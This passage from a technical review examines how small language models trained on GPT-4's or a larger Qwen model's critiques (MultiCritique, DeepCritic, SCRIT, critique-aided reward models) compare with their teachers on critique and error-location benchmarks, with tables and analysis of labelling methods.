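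The students also remained useful on items similar to their training data, provided that those items could be identified. Huang and colleagues built a system that estimates the student's confidence in each verdict from its token probabilities. The student judges the half of the items on which it is most confident, and GPT-4 judges the rest. Over four tests, JudgeLM alone averaged 69.7, the combined system 77.5 and GPT-4 alone 78.9. The combined system halved the cost of using GPT-4, but on average it was slightly less accurate than GPT-4 alone.

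## MultiCritique: GPT-4 judges the critiques of four models

With MultiCritique, Lan and colleagues tried to obtain better training critiques than GPT-4 writes alone, without paying people to check them. Four models, including GPT-4, criticise the same answer. GPT-4 then judges every fault they name and merges the sound criticisms into one critique. The student learns from this merged critique, which could be better than anything GPT-4 writes unaided because it also draws on the other three models' critiques.

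### From four lists of faults to one critique

Lan and colleagues gathered about 10,700 queries covering 123 kinds of task, from recipes and emails to mathematics and code. They had eleven models of different strengths answer the queries and kept three answers to each, about 32,100 in all. For most tasks, a reward model (a model that scores the quality of answers) sorted the answers into weak, medium and good. The reward model was unreliable on mathematics and code, so for those tasks they took good answers from GPT-4o and weak ones from smaller open models.

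Before any model writes a critique, GPT-4 writes a description of what the user wants, a list of criteria for that query, and a reference answer that meets them. Mathematics and coding questions get no reference answer, because reference answers made the critiques too similar.

The four critics are GPT-4, Claude Instant (a small early model from Anthropic), Qwen1.5-72B-Chat and InternLM2-20B-Chat. Each works alone, because in early trials critics that read one another's work produced less varied critiques. Each critique is a list of separate units. A unit covers one fault and gives its location, a description, the criterion it violates, its severity and a suggested fix.

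GPT-4 then receives all four lists and sorts every unit into one of seven categories, which carry penalties:

| GPT-4's finding about the unit | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Sound | 0 |
| Objects to something that is correct | 5 |
| Describes the fault wrongly | 4 |
| Suggests a bad repair | 4 |
| Names the wrong criterion | 2 |
| Misjudges the severity | 1 |
| Suggests a repair that would not help | 1 |

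Finally, GPT-4 merges the sound units, corrects some of the flawed ones and drops the rest. It adds a summary and a score from 1 to 10. The fees for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models came to about $9,300, or 29 cents per critique.

The student receives only the query and the answer to critique. It learns to write the task description, the criteria and the reference answer, and then the merged critique. Its task is harder than that of Prometheus, which receives the rubric and reference answer as input.

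### Pairs of critiques, and a check by revision

Fine-tuning on the merged critiques is still imitation. For reinforcement learning, Lan and colleagues add up the penalties for each critic's units and pair critiques of the same answer whose totals differ by a margin of 5 points. They treat the critique with the lower total as better.

They tested whether the preferred critique in each pair was more useful, because *CriticEval* had found that models are worse at judging critiques than at judging answers. For each critique, four other models with 7 or 8 billion parameters wrote eight revisions of the answer each, 32 in total. A reward model scored the revisions, except in mathematics, where answers were checked against the answer key. They kept a pair only if the preferred critique led to better revisions on average.

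About 19,700 pairs passed. Lan and colleagues trained a second reward model on them to tell the better critique from the worse one, then used its scores as the student's reward. The revision check matters for the ceiling argument because it doesn't rely on GPT-4's judgment of the critique. GPT-4 still proposes which critique is better, but a pair enters the dataset only if it also passes the check.

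### How close the 7B student came

Lan and colleagues' main student was InternLM2-7B, the base model they also used to try the older datasets. In the table, the critique text column again gives GPT-4's grade on *CriticEval*. The next column gives the rank correlation (times 100) between the critic's marks for answers and human marks. The pass rate is the share of mathematics and coding answers that were correct after other models revised them using the critiques.

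| Critic | Critique text | Agreement with human marks | Pass rate after revision | CriticBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B before training | 3.73 | 38.78 | 14.48 | 24.71 |
| After fine-tuning | 5.71 | 58.15 | 19.33 | 75.15 |
| After reinforcement learning | 6.07 | 63.28 | 19.26 | 75.66 |
| The same without the revision check | 4.84 | 63.05 | 18.79 | not given |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 7.90 | 76.09 | 26.88 | 78.75 |

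The student's critiques improved far more than with any of the older datasets, and training closed a little over half the gap to GPT-4. Reinforcement learning did not change the pass rate, even though it raised the grades for critiques of step-by-step mathematics from 4.64 to 5.70. Lan and colleagues attribute the unchanged pass rate to instability in the revision scores. Another possibility is that the student learned to write critiques that GPT-4 grades highly, since GPT-4 both helped to choose the preferred critiques and graded the test. The test's human reference critiques should limit this bias, though they may not remove it.

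GPT-4 leads the student by only 3.1 points overall on CriticBench, which is hard to reconcile with its larger leads in all five groups of problems. It leads by 3.2 points in mathematics, 5.8 in algorithms, 11 in common sense, 12 in code and 29 in symbolic reasoning. Similarly, it leads Llama3-70B-Instruct by 4 to 11 points in every group but by only 2 overall. This could happen because F1 scores don't combine like ordinary averages. But Lan and colleagues took some results from earlier work, and GPT-4's overall score may come from a different calculation.

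This affects the one case in which a student scored higher than its teacher. Lan and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the merged critiques, and its CriticBench score rose from 74.22 to 79.04, against GPT-4's 78.75. This is very weak evidence that a student can surpass its teacher. A lead of 0.3 points on 3,825 items could easily be chance, and GPT-4 was again ahead in four of the five groups, with the Qwen model leading only in mathematics, by 93.45 to 92.55. The Qwen model was also within five points of GPT-4 before this training.

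### Is the teacher the limit, or the student?

If a teacher's quality limits its student's, a better teacher should produce a clearly better student. Lan and colleagues fine-tuned the 7B model separately on each critic's units and on the merged units. The table compares the students with their teachers, whose grades come from the original tests in CriticEval.

| Source of the training critiques | Source's own critique text | Student's critique text | Pass rate after revision |
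|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 7.84 | 5.07 | 18.39 |
| InternLM2-20B | 6.03 | 4.84 | 17.52 |
| Claude Instant | 5.88 | 5.01 | 19.00 |
| Qwen 72B (teacher's grade is for an earlier version) | 5.57 | 4.89 | 17.74 |
| All four, merged by GPT-4 | not graded | 5.17 | 20.92 |

GPT-4's critiques are 1.8 points better than InternLM2-20B's, but the student trained on them is only 0.23 points better than the one trained on InternLM2-20B's. Merging the critiques adds another 0.10. Claude Instant's student nearly equals GPT-4's in text and slightly beats it in pass rate. The strength of the teacher therefore made little difference here, and a 7B model may have been unable to learn everything it could have from GPT-4's critiques.

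However, the experiment isolates the teacher's effect less well than the table suggests. All five students also learned from GPT-4's task descriptions, criteria and reference answers, and 5% of every training set came from the merged data. The student of InternLM2-20B therefore had GPT-4 as a second teacher. Removing the descriptions, criteria and references from the main fine-tuning run lowered its text grade from 5.71 to 5.12, a bigger drop than from replacing GPT-4 with InternLM2-20B as the teacher. The weaker critics also had this material when they wrote the training critiques, so those critiques were probably closer to GPT-4's than the critics' unaided grades imply.

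Other results from the same work suggest that the choice of student matters more than the choice of teacher. When the training data was the same, agreement with human marks ranged from 51.87 for a Llama3-8B student to 64.82 for the Qwen2.5-7B student, a spread of 13 points. Changing the teacher of one student moved the same measure by less than 4 points. The Qwen model was already well ahead before training, when it scored 62.50 and the Llama model scored 37.20.

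A further experiment suggests that much of the training brought out abilities the student already had. Lan and colleagues fine-tuned InternLM2.5-7B-Chat with and without the critiques of mathematics and code. Its score on CriticBench's mathematics problems rose from 59.46 to 88.56 with them and to 88.44 without them, so GPT-4's critiques of mathematics added almost nothing to the student's verdicts in that subject. Perhaps the student could already recognise wrong solutions and only needed to learn the habit of checking and the format of a verdict. On algorithm problems, however, the score was 11 points lower without the critiques of mathematics and code.

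More data of the same kind didn't help much either. The student improved up to about 12,000 of the 32,000 available examples, then levelled off.

Work on distillation, or training one model on another's output, gives some reason to expect only a weak link between a teacher's strength and its student's. In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), a better teacher helped a student of fixed size up to a point, then made it worse because the teacher's predictions had become harder to match. Students larger than their teacher could outperform it if they had enough compute. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a longer training run changes which teacher is best, so the limit doesn't depend only on the student's size. These results concern students that learn to match the teacher's probabilities for every token. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought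 Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) warns that they don't automatically apply to students that copy finished text, as critics do. In MultiCritique, the strongest single teacher still produced the best-graded critiques, so extra teacher strength helped little but did no harm.

A large student would be a better test of the teacher's limit, because a small one evidently reaches its own limits first. Lan and colleagues made preliminary attempts with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which they note already beats GPT-4 on both benchmarks, and report only small gains. A student that is already the better critic has little to gain from GPT-4's merged critiques. This agrees with the ceiling argument, although a few preliminary runs can't establish it.

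Pooling critiques from four teachers may have achieved little because the critiques added little to one another. The merged critiques are hardly longer than GPT-4's own, with an average of 4.08 units against 4.02, though some of GPT-4's units were presumably replaced by better ones. The four models' severity ratings also agreed with one another (0.78) nearly as well as those from repeated runs of the system did (0.86). The clearest benefit of pooling was a pass rate 2.5 points higher than with GPT-4's critiques alone. Even that is uncertain, because the full training set, which included GPT-4's summaries and marks, gave a lower pass rate (19.33) than the reduced set used here (20.92).

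### How well a model can judge a critique

Everything in the pipeline depends on GPT-4 sorting the units correctly. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Critique of Critique*, gave meta-critique a definition that makes its accuracy measurable. They break a critique into the smallest statements that make sense alone and calculate two proportions:

precision = true statements in the critique / all statements in the critique

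recall = statements of a reference critique that the critique covers / all statements in the reference critique

The harmonic mean of the two is the critique's score. An invented fault lowers precision, and a missed fault lowers recall.

GPT-4 was correct 88% to 89% of the time when judging whether a statement was true, and 85% to 87% of the time when judging whether a critique covered it. A postgraduate student who did the same work on a sample of 100 was correct 85% to 90% of the time. When GPT-4 had no reference answer prepared in advance, its accuracy in judging whether statements in model-written critiques were true fell from 88% to 81%.

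The near-human accuracy is less reassuring because GPT-4 wrote the reference answers and reference critiques that the human annotators also used. An error in a reference could mislead both the annotators and GPT-4 in the same way, and their shared mistake would count as agreement. Recall has a similar problem because a critic gets no credit for finding a fault that GPT-4's reference critique missed. Critiques written by people had the highest precision of the five sources that Sun and colleagues ranked, 83%, but their recall was only 61%. They contained about three statements each, while GPT-4's references contained seven.

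*CriticEval* asked models to give each critique a single mark, using a human critique as a reference. GPT-4-Turbo's marks had a correlation of 66 (out of 100) with human marks, compared with 79 between people. Without the human critique, its correlation fell to 47, and the next best model's was 22. In MultiCritique, GPT-4 has no human critique either, but it sees three other models' critiques and usually a reference answer. It also judges one unit at a time, which is easier than grading a whole critique. It is therefore probably more reliable than GPT-4-Turbo was without the human critique, though nobody has compared its judgments of these units with people's.

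Lan and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct repeat the sorting on 200 examples, and the two models agreed with GPT-4 about whether a unit was correct 71% and 72% of the time (chance would be 50%). Lan and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't depend on GPT-4. But when two models disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong. If GPT-4 and the other model erred equally often and independently, each would be wrong on about 17% of the units, and any further mistakes they shared would add to that.

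Later work is more favorable to meta-critique. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) argues that judging a critique is easier than writing one, and reports experiments with people and models that support this, contrary to CriticEval's result. The two results may not conflict, since checking one stated objection is easier than grading a whole critique, including what it leaves out. In *CAPE* (2025), checking whether each reported problem existed cut the share of invented problems from 19% to 4%. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) uses a similar check because a critic rewarded only for correct scores can invent faults without penalty. Grading whole critiques still has pitfalls. For example, *MM-CRITIC* (2025) found that GPT-4.1 tends to give longer critiques higher marks.

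### Why the revision check was needed

Without the revision check, reinforcement learning lowered the grade for critique text to 4.84, almost a point below that of the fine-tuned model it started from. Lan and colleagues attribute this to noise in GPT-4's judgements. But noise alone doesn't explain why the student's marks for answers improved about as much as they did with the check (63.05 without it, 63.28 with it) while its text got worse.

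The scoring rule may be part of the explanation. GPT-4's categories all concern what a critic wrote, not what it failed to mention, so the penalties measure something like what Sun and colleagues call precision and ignore recall. Suppose one critique names five real faults and describes two others wrongly, for a total penalty of 8, while another makes a single safe remark and has a penalty of 0. The second critique ranks higher, and a student trained on many such pairs would learn to say little. In CriticEval, overlooked faults and missing or poor suggestions were already the most common failings of models' critiques.

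The revision check would usually discard this pair, since a generator can repair more of the answer with the first critique than with the second. Lan and colleagues don't report whether the student's critiques became shorter without the check, so this is a conjecture. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's revisions of non-technical answers improved slightly even without the check, from 5.78 to 5.99 out of 10, which is evidence against it.

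### What GPT-4 still cannot correct

Suppose that GPT-4 misses the false identity from the ProcessBench example, cos θ = cos(180° − θ), when it writes its own critique, and Qwen objects that the sign is wrong. GPT-4 can easily check that objection and add it to the merged critique. The student then learns to catch an error that GPT-4 missed. In this way, the student can surpass GPT-4's unaided performance whenever GPT-4 can recognise a fault that it didn't find itself.

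Now suppose that GPT-4 accepts the false identity. It will classify Qwen's objection as an attack on something correct, which carries the heaviest penalty, and leave it out of the merged critique. Fine-tuning then teaches the student to accept the step, because the revision check doesn't apply to merged critiques. In the pairs, Qwen's critique is ranked as the worse one because it found the error. The check will probably drop this pair, since it can compare the revised answers with the key. But it never reverses a pair, so the student doesn't learn to prefer Qwen's critique. An essay or a piece of advice has no key, so whether the pair is kept depends on the reward model's scores for the revisions.

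## DeepCritic: a 7B critic that equals its teacher by copying and passes it with labels

GPT-4 taught Lan and colleagues' students and also graded most of their critiques, so it is hard to tell whether any student could have become better than GPT-4. *DeepCritic* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses mathematics problems, where people had already marked the first wrong step in thousands of solutions, so no model had to do the grading. The teacher is Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and the student is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, about a tenth of its size. The paper reports scores for the teacher, the student after training on the teacher's critiques, and the same student after reinforcement learning, all on the same six sets of solutions, so the scores can be compared directly.

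### Three passes over every step

The training solutions come from PRM800K, a dataset from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). Human annotators judged about 800,000 steps in solutions that a model based on GPT-4 wrote for the MATH set of competition problems. Lightman and colleagues deliberately showed the annotators many solutions that looked convincing but ended in a wrong answer.

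A model that critiques a whole solution at once tends to restate each step and approve it. Yang and colleagues therefore had the teacher critique one step at a time. In a second pass, the teacher read its first critique and either checked the step by another method or looked for faults in the critique. In a third pass, it merged the results of the first two into one text, which reads as if the writer had checked the step, hesitated and checked again. The critique of a flawed solution stops at the first wrong step.

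Human labels determined which of these critiques the student copied. For every step, Yang and colleagues sampled 16 second-pass critiques and picked one at random from those whose verdict matched the label. They kept a solution only if the verdicts on all its steps matched. About 4,500 solutions remained, with critiques of 27,806 steps. For 1,303 of those steps, the teacher's first verdict was wrong and its second was right. Without the labels, the teacher could not have identified which of its 16 verdicts were correct.

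### A reward for naming the right step

The second stage is reinforcement learning. The student writes eight critiques of the same solution, each ending with the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if there is none. A critique earns a reward of 1 if that number matches the label and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares each reward r_i with the others in its group:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the eight rewards) / standard deviation of the eight rewards

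Training makes critiques with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If two of the eight critiques are right, each right one gets an A of about +1.7 and each wrong one gets about −0.6. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the rewards don't differ, so the student learns nothing from that solution.

Labels reveal a systematic error, but they can correct it only if the student sometimes finds the right answer by itself. A student that names the right step in 10% of attempts has a 57% chance of naming it at least once in eight attempts. At 1%, the chance falls to 8%.

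Yang and colleagues trained two versions of the student this way. One used human labels for 40,700 solutions from PRM800K. The other used labels for 14,200 solutions that they estimated without human annotators, by a method from *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023). To label a step, one cuts the solution off after it, has a model finish the solution N times, and compares the final answers with the answer key:

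soft label = continuations that reach the correct answer / N

hard label = 1 if at least one continuation reaches it, otherwise 0

In the cosine problem from ProcessBench, a model that continues from cos 208° can still reach the correct answer, 152. Once the false identity has turned cos 208° into cos 28°, most continuations will give 28 as the answer.

Yang and colleagues applied a stricter rule. They counted a step as the first error only if every continuation from it and from all later steps failed, while more than half of the continuations from each earlier step succeeded. They discarded flawed solutions in which no step met this condition. They counted a solution with a correct final answer as sound only if most continuations from every step succeeded. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model the student started from, generated the continuations, so the labels required an answer key but no model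 stronger than the student.

### Before and after

The table gives the average error-location F1 over the six sets. The last two columns average the separate accuracies on flawed and sound solutions.

| Critic | Average F1 | First error found in flawed solutions | Sound solutions passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 34.1 | 21.9% | 83.9% |
| Teacher, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 54.6 | 39.9% | 92.6% |
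| Student after copying | 54.1 | 40.6% | 82.3% |
| Student after estimated labels | 63.5 | 53.4% | 78.5% |
| Student after human labels | 67.1 | 56.9% | 81.9% |
| GPT-4o | 58.2 | 44.5% | 87.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.4 | 50.3% | 87.2% |

After training on the teacher's critiques, the student scored within half a point of the teacher. Reinforcement learning then raised its score to 9 points above the teacher's with estimated labels and 12.5 points above with human labels. Both versions also outscored GPT-4o on average. The version trained with human labels beat the teacher on all six test sets, and the version trained with estimated labels beat it on five. The human-labelled training set was almost three times as large, so the 3.6-point gap between the two versions can't be credited to human annotation alone.

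After copying, the student nearly tied with its teacher on average, but the results varied by type of problem. On the grade-school problems in ProcessBench, the student scored 59.2 and its teacher 72.2. The student led by 61.2 to 52.4 on the harder MATH problems, the kind covered by all the critiques it had copied.

Even the best student wrongly rejects 18% of sound solutions, compared with the teacher's 7%. At these rates, the teacher judges more solutions correctly overall unless at least 39% of them are flawed. If one solution in ten is flawed, the teacher is right about 87% of the time and the student about 79%. The student probably learned little from the copied critiques about when to approve a solution, because roughly 4,100 of the 4,500 were about flawed solutions.

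Other teams have also found that rewards improve critics more than copying does. *StepWiser* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that judges fine-tuned on a fixed set of filtered examples soon stop improving, and it uses reinforcement learning instead. In *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025), a reward for accurate critiques raised the share of wrong steps detected from 31.6% to 57.3%, with GPT-5-mini supplying the reference labels. Copying is still useful as preparation. In *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (2026), a small critic trained without this step produced malformed output, such as repeated verdict tags.

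### Is the comparison with the teacher fair?

The student copied critiques that the teacher wrote in three passes, with up to 16 attempts at the second and human labels to choose among them, but the teacher was tested on a single pass. A perfect copy of that data should have scored above the teacher. The student only tied, perhaps because 4,500 examples were too few or a 7B model was too small. The tie therefore doesn't support the ceiling argument, because it happened when the help in the data and the losses in copying canceled out.

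The teacher's score also depends on the prompt and the sampling method. Zheng and colleagues found that the same 72B model averaged 58.5 on ProcessBench, or 61.2 with voting. Yang and colleagues got 52.4 on the same four parts, using one answer sampled at a moderate temperature and a prompt they had rewritten because the original made models give a verdict without reasoning first. Their copying student also scored 52.4, while the student trained with estimated labels scored 61.9 and the one trained with human labels scored 66.3. Compared with the teacher's best known score of 61.2, the copying student is nearly 9 points behind, the second is about level, and only the third is clearly ahead. Majority voting over eight answers raises the third student's score to 69.9. A better test of the teacher would use its own three-pass procedure without labels, but Yang and colleagues give no score for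 that.

The students may also have seen some of the test problems in training. One of the six test sets is the test portion of PRM800K, so its solutions and labels come from the same source as the training data. Another, the MATH part of ProcessBench, takes its problems from the MATH test set, and Lightman and colleagues had put about 4,500 of that set's 5,000 problems into PRM800K's training data. Zheng and colleagues removed the shared problems before they trained a model on PRM800K. Yang and colleagues mention no such step, so their students may have seen many of these problems before, though with different solutions. Without these two sets, the copying student falls 3.6 points behind the teacher. The student rewarded using human labels still leads by about 10 points, down from 12.5, so most of its lead does not come from this overlap.

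That lead is less impressive when compared with the results of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned to solve problems by copying DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning and had no training as a critic. It scored 63.4, well above the 72B teacher and level with the student trained on estimated labels. With a majority vote of eight, it reached 69.9, just behind the 70.5 of the student trained on human labels. Much of the DeepCritic student's gain may therefore come from a habit of long, careful reasoning. The 72B teacher was also not an especially strong critic, since OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, scored 87.9 on ProcessBench in Zheng and colleagues' tests.

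### How far to trust an estimated label

A sampled label measures whether a model can still reach the right answer, which is not quite the same as whether the step is true. A good model may notice a mistake and repair it, so a false step passes. A weak one may fail to finish a correct but difficult argument, so a true step fails. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, measured the damage by training 7B process reward models on different labels and testing them on ProcessBench:

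| Source of the labels | Solutions | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 |

The model trained on human labels did best, although it used less than a third of the data. The weakness of sampled labels is clearest in solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step. A model trained on the original *Math-Shepherd* data located the error in only 3.8% of these cases, compared with 38.2% for the model trained on human labels.

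Sampled labels become much more useful when combined with another imperfect source. Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions for which the sampled labels and the 72B judge agreed on where the error was. Their final 7B model, trained on the filtered labels, scored 73.5, compared with 61.2 for the judge. It found 53.9% of the errors in solutions that reached correct answers. The judge also taught DeepCritic, so two 7B students have now passed it at locating errors, with help from labels it did not supply. But this second student only marks steps and writes no critiques. The filter alone can't explain its score either, because in an earlier trial on 860,000 solutions, training on the filtered labels only matched training on the judge's labels, though it used 40% of the data.

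A 72B version trained by the same method reached 78.3, so a larger model can evidently benefit from such labels too. Yang and colleagues did not train DeepCritic's teacher on the labels, and it might have regained its lead over the student if they had.

DeepCritic's strict labelling rule also discards solutions with ambiguous evidence, which may be why its estimated labels worked so well. Some noise will remain under any such rule. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), which applies step labels to writing software tests, corrected 46 of 450 labels (about 10%) after a manual check.

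The hard label is also crude because it approves any step from which at least one continuation succeeds, even if the step has made success much less likely. Xiong and colleagues instead compare the success rate before and after each step, so they can mark a step wrong if it lowers the rate. Sampling also takes a lot of compute, because every step needs its own continuations. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) describes a binary search that tests the middle of the solution, then the middle of whichever half contains the error. For a solution of 16 steps, it needs about four rounds of sampling instead of 16. Every version of the method still needs an answer key.

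### The right step for the wrong reason

The reward depends only on the number at the end of the critique. Tang and colleagues' critic, SCRIT, learns from critiques it wrote with the solution in view. They found that critics sometimes name the right step without understanding the mistake. In one of their examples, the critic correctly located the error in a problem about handshakes but gave the answer as 22 instead of 12. They therefore count a location as correct only if the critic's corrected solution is also right, a check that Yang and colleagues did not make.

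An example that Yang and colleagues present as a success shows why this matters. The problem asks for the smallest perfect square that is the sum of four consecutive positive even integers. The solution lets x be the smallest integer, sets the sum 4x + 12 equal to y², and claims that y − 2 and y + 2 must both be divisible by 4. The untrained 7B model approves this step. The trained critic rejects it, with a long argument that y only has to be even. But the claim is true. Since x is even, x + 3 is odd, so y is twice an odd number and both y − 2 and y + 2 are multiples of 4. The solution doesn't explain this, but the critique calls the claim itself wrong. The critique would still have earned the full reward in training, because its verdict agrees with the marked error.

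Yang and colleagues also print a complete critique of a solution that looks for the remainder when 2⁸ is divided by 5. The critic accepts a rule that multiplying the remainders of 2ⁿ and 2ⁿ⁺¹ gives the remainder of 2ⁿ⁺². The rule fails for n = 0, where the product is 2 but the remainder of 2² is 4. In the next step, the critic correctly objects to the remainder given for 2⁸ but approves the one given for 2⁷, which is 4 and should be 3. Two examples can't establish how often the critic makes such mistakes, but Yang and colleagues chose both to demonstrate how it works.

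Revision results give better evidence that the critiques are useful. Yang and colleagues had the critic's former teacher, the 72B model, solve problems and then revise the solutions that the 7B critic, trained with human labels, judged to be wrong. On MATH500, a set of 500 problems that Lightman and colleagues had kept out of PRM800K's training data, the 72B model's accuracy rose from 77.0% to 82.0%. Revision corrected 35 wrong solutions and spoiled 10 right ones, a difference too large to attribute to chance. With critiques from the untrained 7B model, accuracy fell to 76.2%. On 60 problems from the AIME competitions of 2024 and 2025, the trained critic raised the number of correct answers from seven to nine, too small a change to show that the critiques helped.

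So a small critic can help a model ten times its size. We don't know whether it helps more than the teacher's own critiques would, because Yang and colleagues didn't test the teacher or the copying student in this role. They also didn't separate the effect of the critique from the effect of just telling the generator that its solution is wrong. Some of the critiques may also contain the answer. Yang and colleagues report the distilled DeepSeek model's higher result, 83.4%, separately because that model often solved the problem in its critique, but the DeepCritic critique about 2⁸ also gives the correct final answer. Rewarding the critic when the revised answer is right, as in *Critique-RL*, would make the reward depend on the critique's text, though it would also reward a critic for supplying the answer.

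### Critiques as an aid to a reward model

Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, also combined a model's critiques with human labels, but their student doesn't write critiques. It is a reward model that reads them. They started with 5,000 pairs of chat answers in which a person had marked the better one. A language model wrote a short critique of each answer, and the reward model learned to give the preferred answer and its critique a higher score than the other answer and its critique. For a prompt x, answers y⁺ (preferred) and y⁻, and their critiques c⁺ and c⁻, the loss on one pair is

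−log σ( r(x, y⁺, c⁺) − r(x, y⁻, c⁻) − m )

Here r is the reward model's score, σ is the logistic function, and m is a margin that is larger when the person's preference was stronger.

To check whether the reward model was just absorbing the critique writer's knowledge, Ye and colleagues asked one of their critique writers, Cohere's Command R+, to score each test answer from 0 to 10. They treated the accuracy of these scores as an upper bound on the accuracy of any model distilled from Command R+. The test answers came from RewardBench, which contains 2,985 pairs of answers in which one is known to be better. The reward models in the table started from a 35B base model.

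| Judge | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model without critiques | 24.9% | 69.3% | 60.0% | 71.8% |
| Reward model with Command R+'s critiques | 30.7% | 71.5% | 61.8% | 81.4% |
| Command R+'s own marks | 54.6% | 27.7% | 67.1% | 6.7% |
| Command R+'s own marks, after writing a critique | 56.7% | 36.4% | 72.9% | 36.9% |

The reward model with critiques far exceeds the supposed bound on reasoning and hard chat, and stays below it on the other two categories. But Command R+'s 6.7% on reasoning can't be the limit of its ability, since random guessing would score 50%. Ye and colleagues explain that Command R+ often gave both answers the same score, and they counted every tie as an error. Even if all its errors were ties, splitting them at random would raise its reasoning score to only about 53%, or 68% after writing a critique. The reward model still leads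 on reasoning after this correction, but its lead on hard chat nearly disappears, because the same correction could bring Command R+ to 68% there.

Most of that lead comes from the human preferences. The reward model without critiques already reached 71.8% on reasoning, and the critiques added about 10 points. They helped most when human labels were scarce. On the whole benchmark, 5,000 pairs with critiques from Command R+ worked about as well as 90,000 without them, but at 200,000 pairs the two kinds of reward model performed about equally. The reward model also depends on Command R+, its supposed teacher, to critique every answer it scores. When Ye and colleagues started from Command R, which had already learned from a large amount of preference data, critiques from Command R+ lowered its accuracy on reasoning from 90.3% to 72.8%.

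## SCRIT: a model trained on its own critiques, written with the solution in view

Tang and colleagues built SCRIT to make Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, DeepCritic's teacher, a better critic by training it on its own critiques. By the ceiling argument, copying alone should achieve nothing, because student and teacher start out identical, so any improvement must come from something else. SCRIT gives the model a correct solution to use while writing critiques, and the model discards critiques whose corrections fail a check.

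### From 452,000 problems to 170,000 critiques

Tang and colleagues start with 452,000 mathematics problems, from grade school to olympiad level, each with a reference answer. Seven other models attempt every problem once. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct compares their final answers with the reference answers and sorts the solutions into right and wrong. Tang and colleagues keep only problems with at least one right and one wrong solution, and they limit how many solutions each model contributes. This leaves 665,000 solutions, half of them wrong.

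When the 72B model critiques a solution, it also receives a different, correct solution to the same problem as a reference. It first lists the reference's main ideas, crucial steps and likely pitfalls. It then comments on the solution it is critiquing step by step, stops at the first error, and gives a verdict with the number of that step. Finally, it writes a correction that keeps the original steps up to the error and completes the solution from there.

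Without a reference solution, the model often marks wrong steps as correct, which Tang and colleagues call rubber-stamping. In the cosine problem from ProcessBench, the reference arrives at 152 and the solution being critiqued ends in 28. The mismatch is evidence of an error, and the model can look for the step where the two solutions diverge. But a reference also lets the model skip checking the steps. It can mark all the earlier steps as correct and the last one as wrong just because the final answers differ.

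SCRIT tries to remove such critiques by checking the corrected solution. The same model, this time without the reference solution, critiques the correction as it would any other solution, and SCRIT keeps the original critique only if the model finds no error. If the original critique places the error too late, the real error remains in the correction, where the check can find it. But a critique that wrongly places the error at a sound early step can still pass, because the model rewrites everything after that step.

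About 342,000 critiques (51.4%) pass the check. Tang and colleagues then balance critiques of right and wrong solutions, which leaves 170,000. They don't report separate pass rates for the two kinds, but if they kept every critique of the scarcer kind, about a quarter of the critiques of wrong solutions passed, compared with three quarters of the critiques of right solutions.

For training, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) remove the reference from the model's input. They also leave the analysis of the reference out of the target text, as they explain in the first version of their paper, *Enabling Scalable Oversight via Self-Evolving Critic*.

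### Better at other models' mistakes than at its own

The first three rows of the table give the share of questions with a correct final answer after the critic critiques and corrects a solution, averaged over the eight sets of mathematics and science questions in RealCritic.

| Test | Before training | After SCRIT | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections of wrong solutions | 39.7% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
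| Corrections of mixed solutions, half of them right | 57.7% | 62.1% | 65.7% |
| Corrections of the untrained model's own solutions | 61.7% | 62.9% | 65.8% |
| Error-location F1, altered rules | 37.8 | 45.0 | 58.9 |

The last row averages the test portion of PRM800K and the four parts of ProcessBench. Tang and colleagues require the critic's correction to be right but accept a step number that is off by one, so these F1 scores are not comparable with those reported for DeepCritic.

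The ten-point gain came from a test that contains only wrong solutions, so it doesn't penalise false alarms. On the mixed set, where a critic that changed nothing would score 50%, the gain is 4.4 points. More than half of that comes from MMLU-STEM, which has multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics, and where the score rose from 42.1% to 64.7%. The average gain on the other seven sets is 1.8 points. Before training, the model scored lower on MMLU-STEM than it would have by leaving every answer unchanged, so training on mathematics may have corrected the way it handled these questions without improving its knowledge of science.

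On the model's own solutions, the gain is only 1.2 points, or 0.2 without MMLU-STEM. RealCritic also reports the untrained model's score on the same questions with no critique, which the SCRIT paper does not. That score is 64.0%, slightly higher than the 62.9% reached after the trained critic revised the answers. The difference may be noise, since the two papers also report slightly different scores for the untrained model's self-critique (61.0% and 61.7%). But there is no sign that SCRIT taught the model to improve its own answers. The answers did contain errors that a better critic could correct, since o1-mini's corrections raised the score to 65.8%.

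### Can a model correct its own reasoning unaided?

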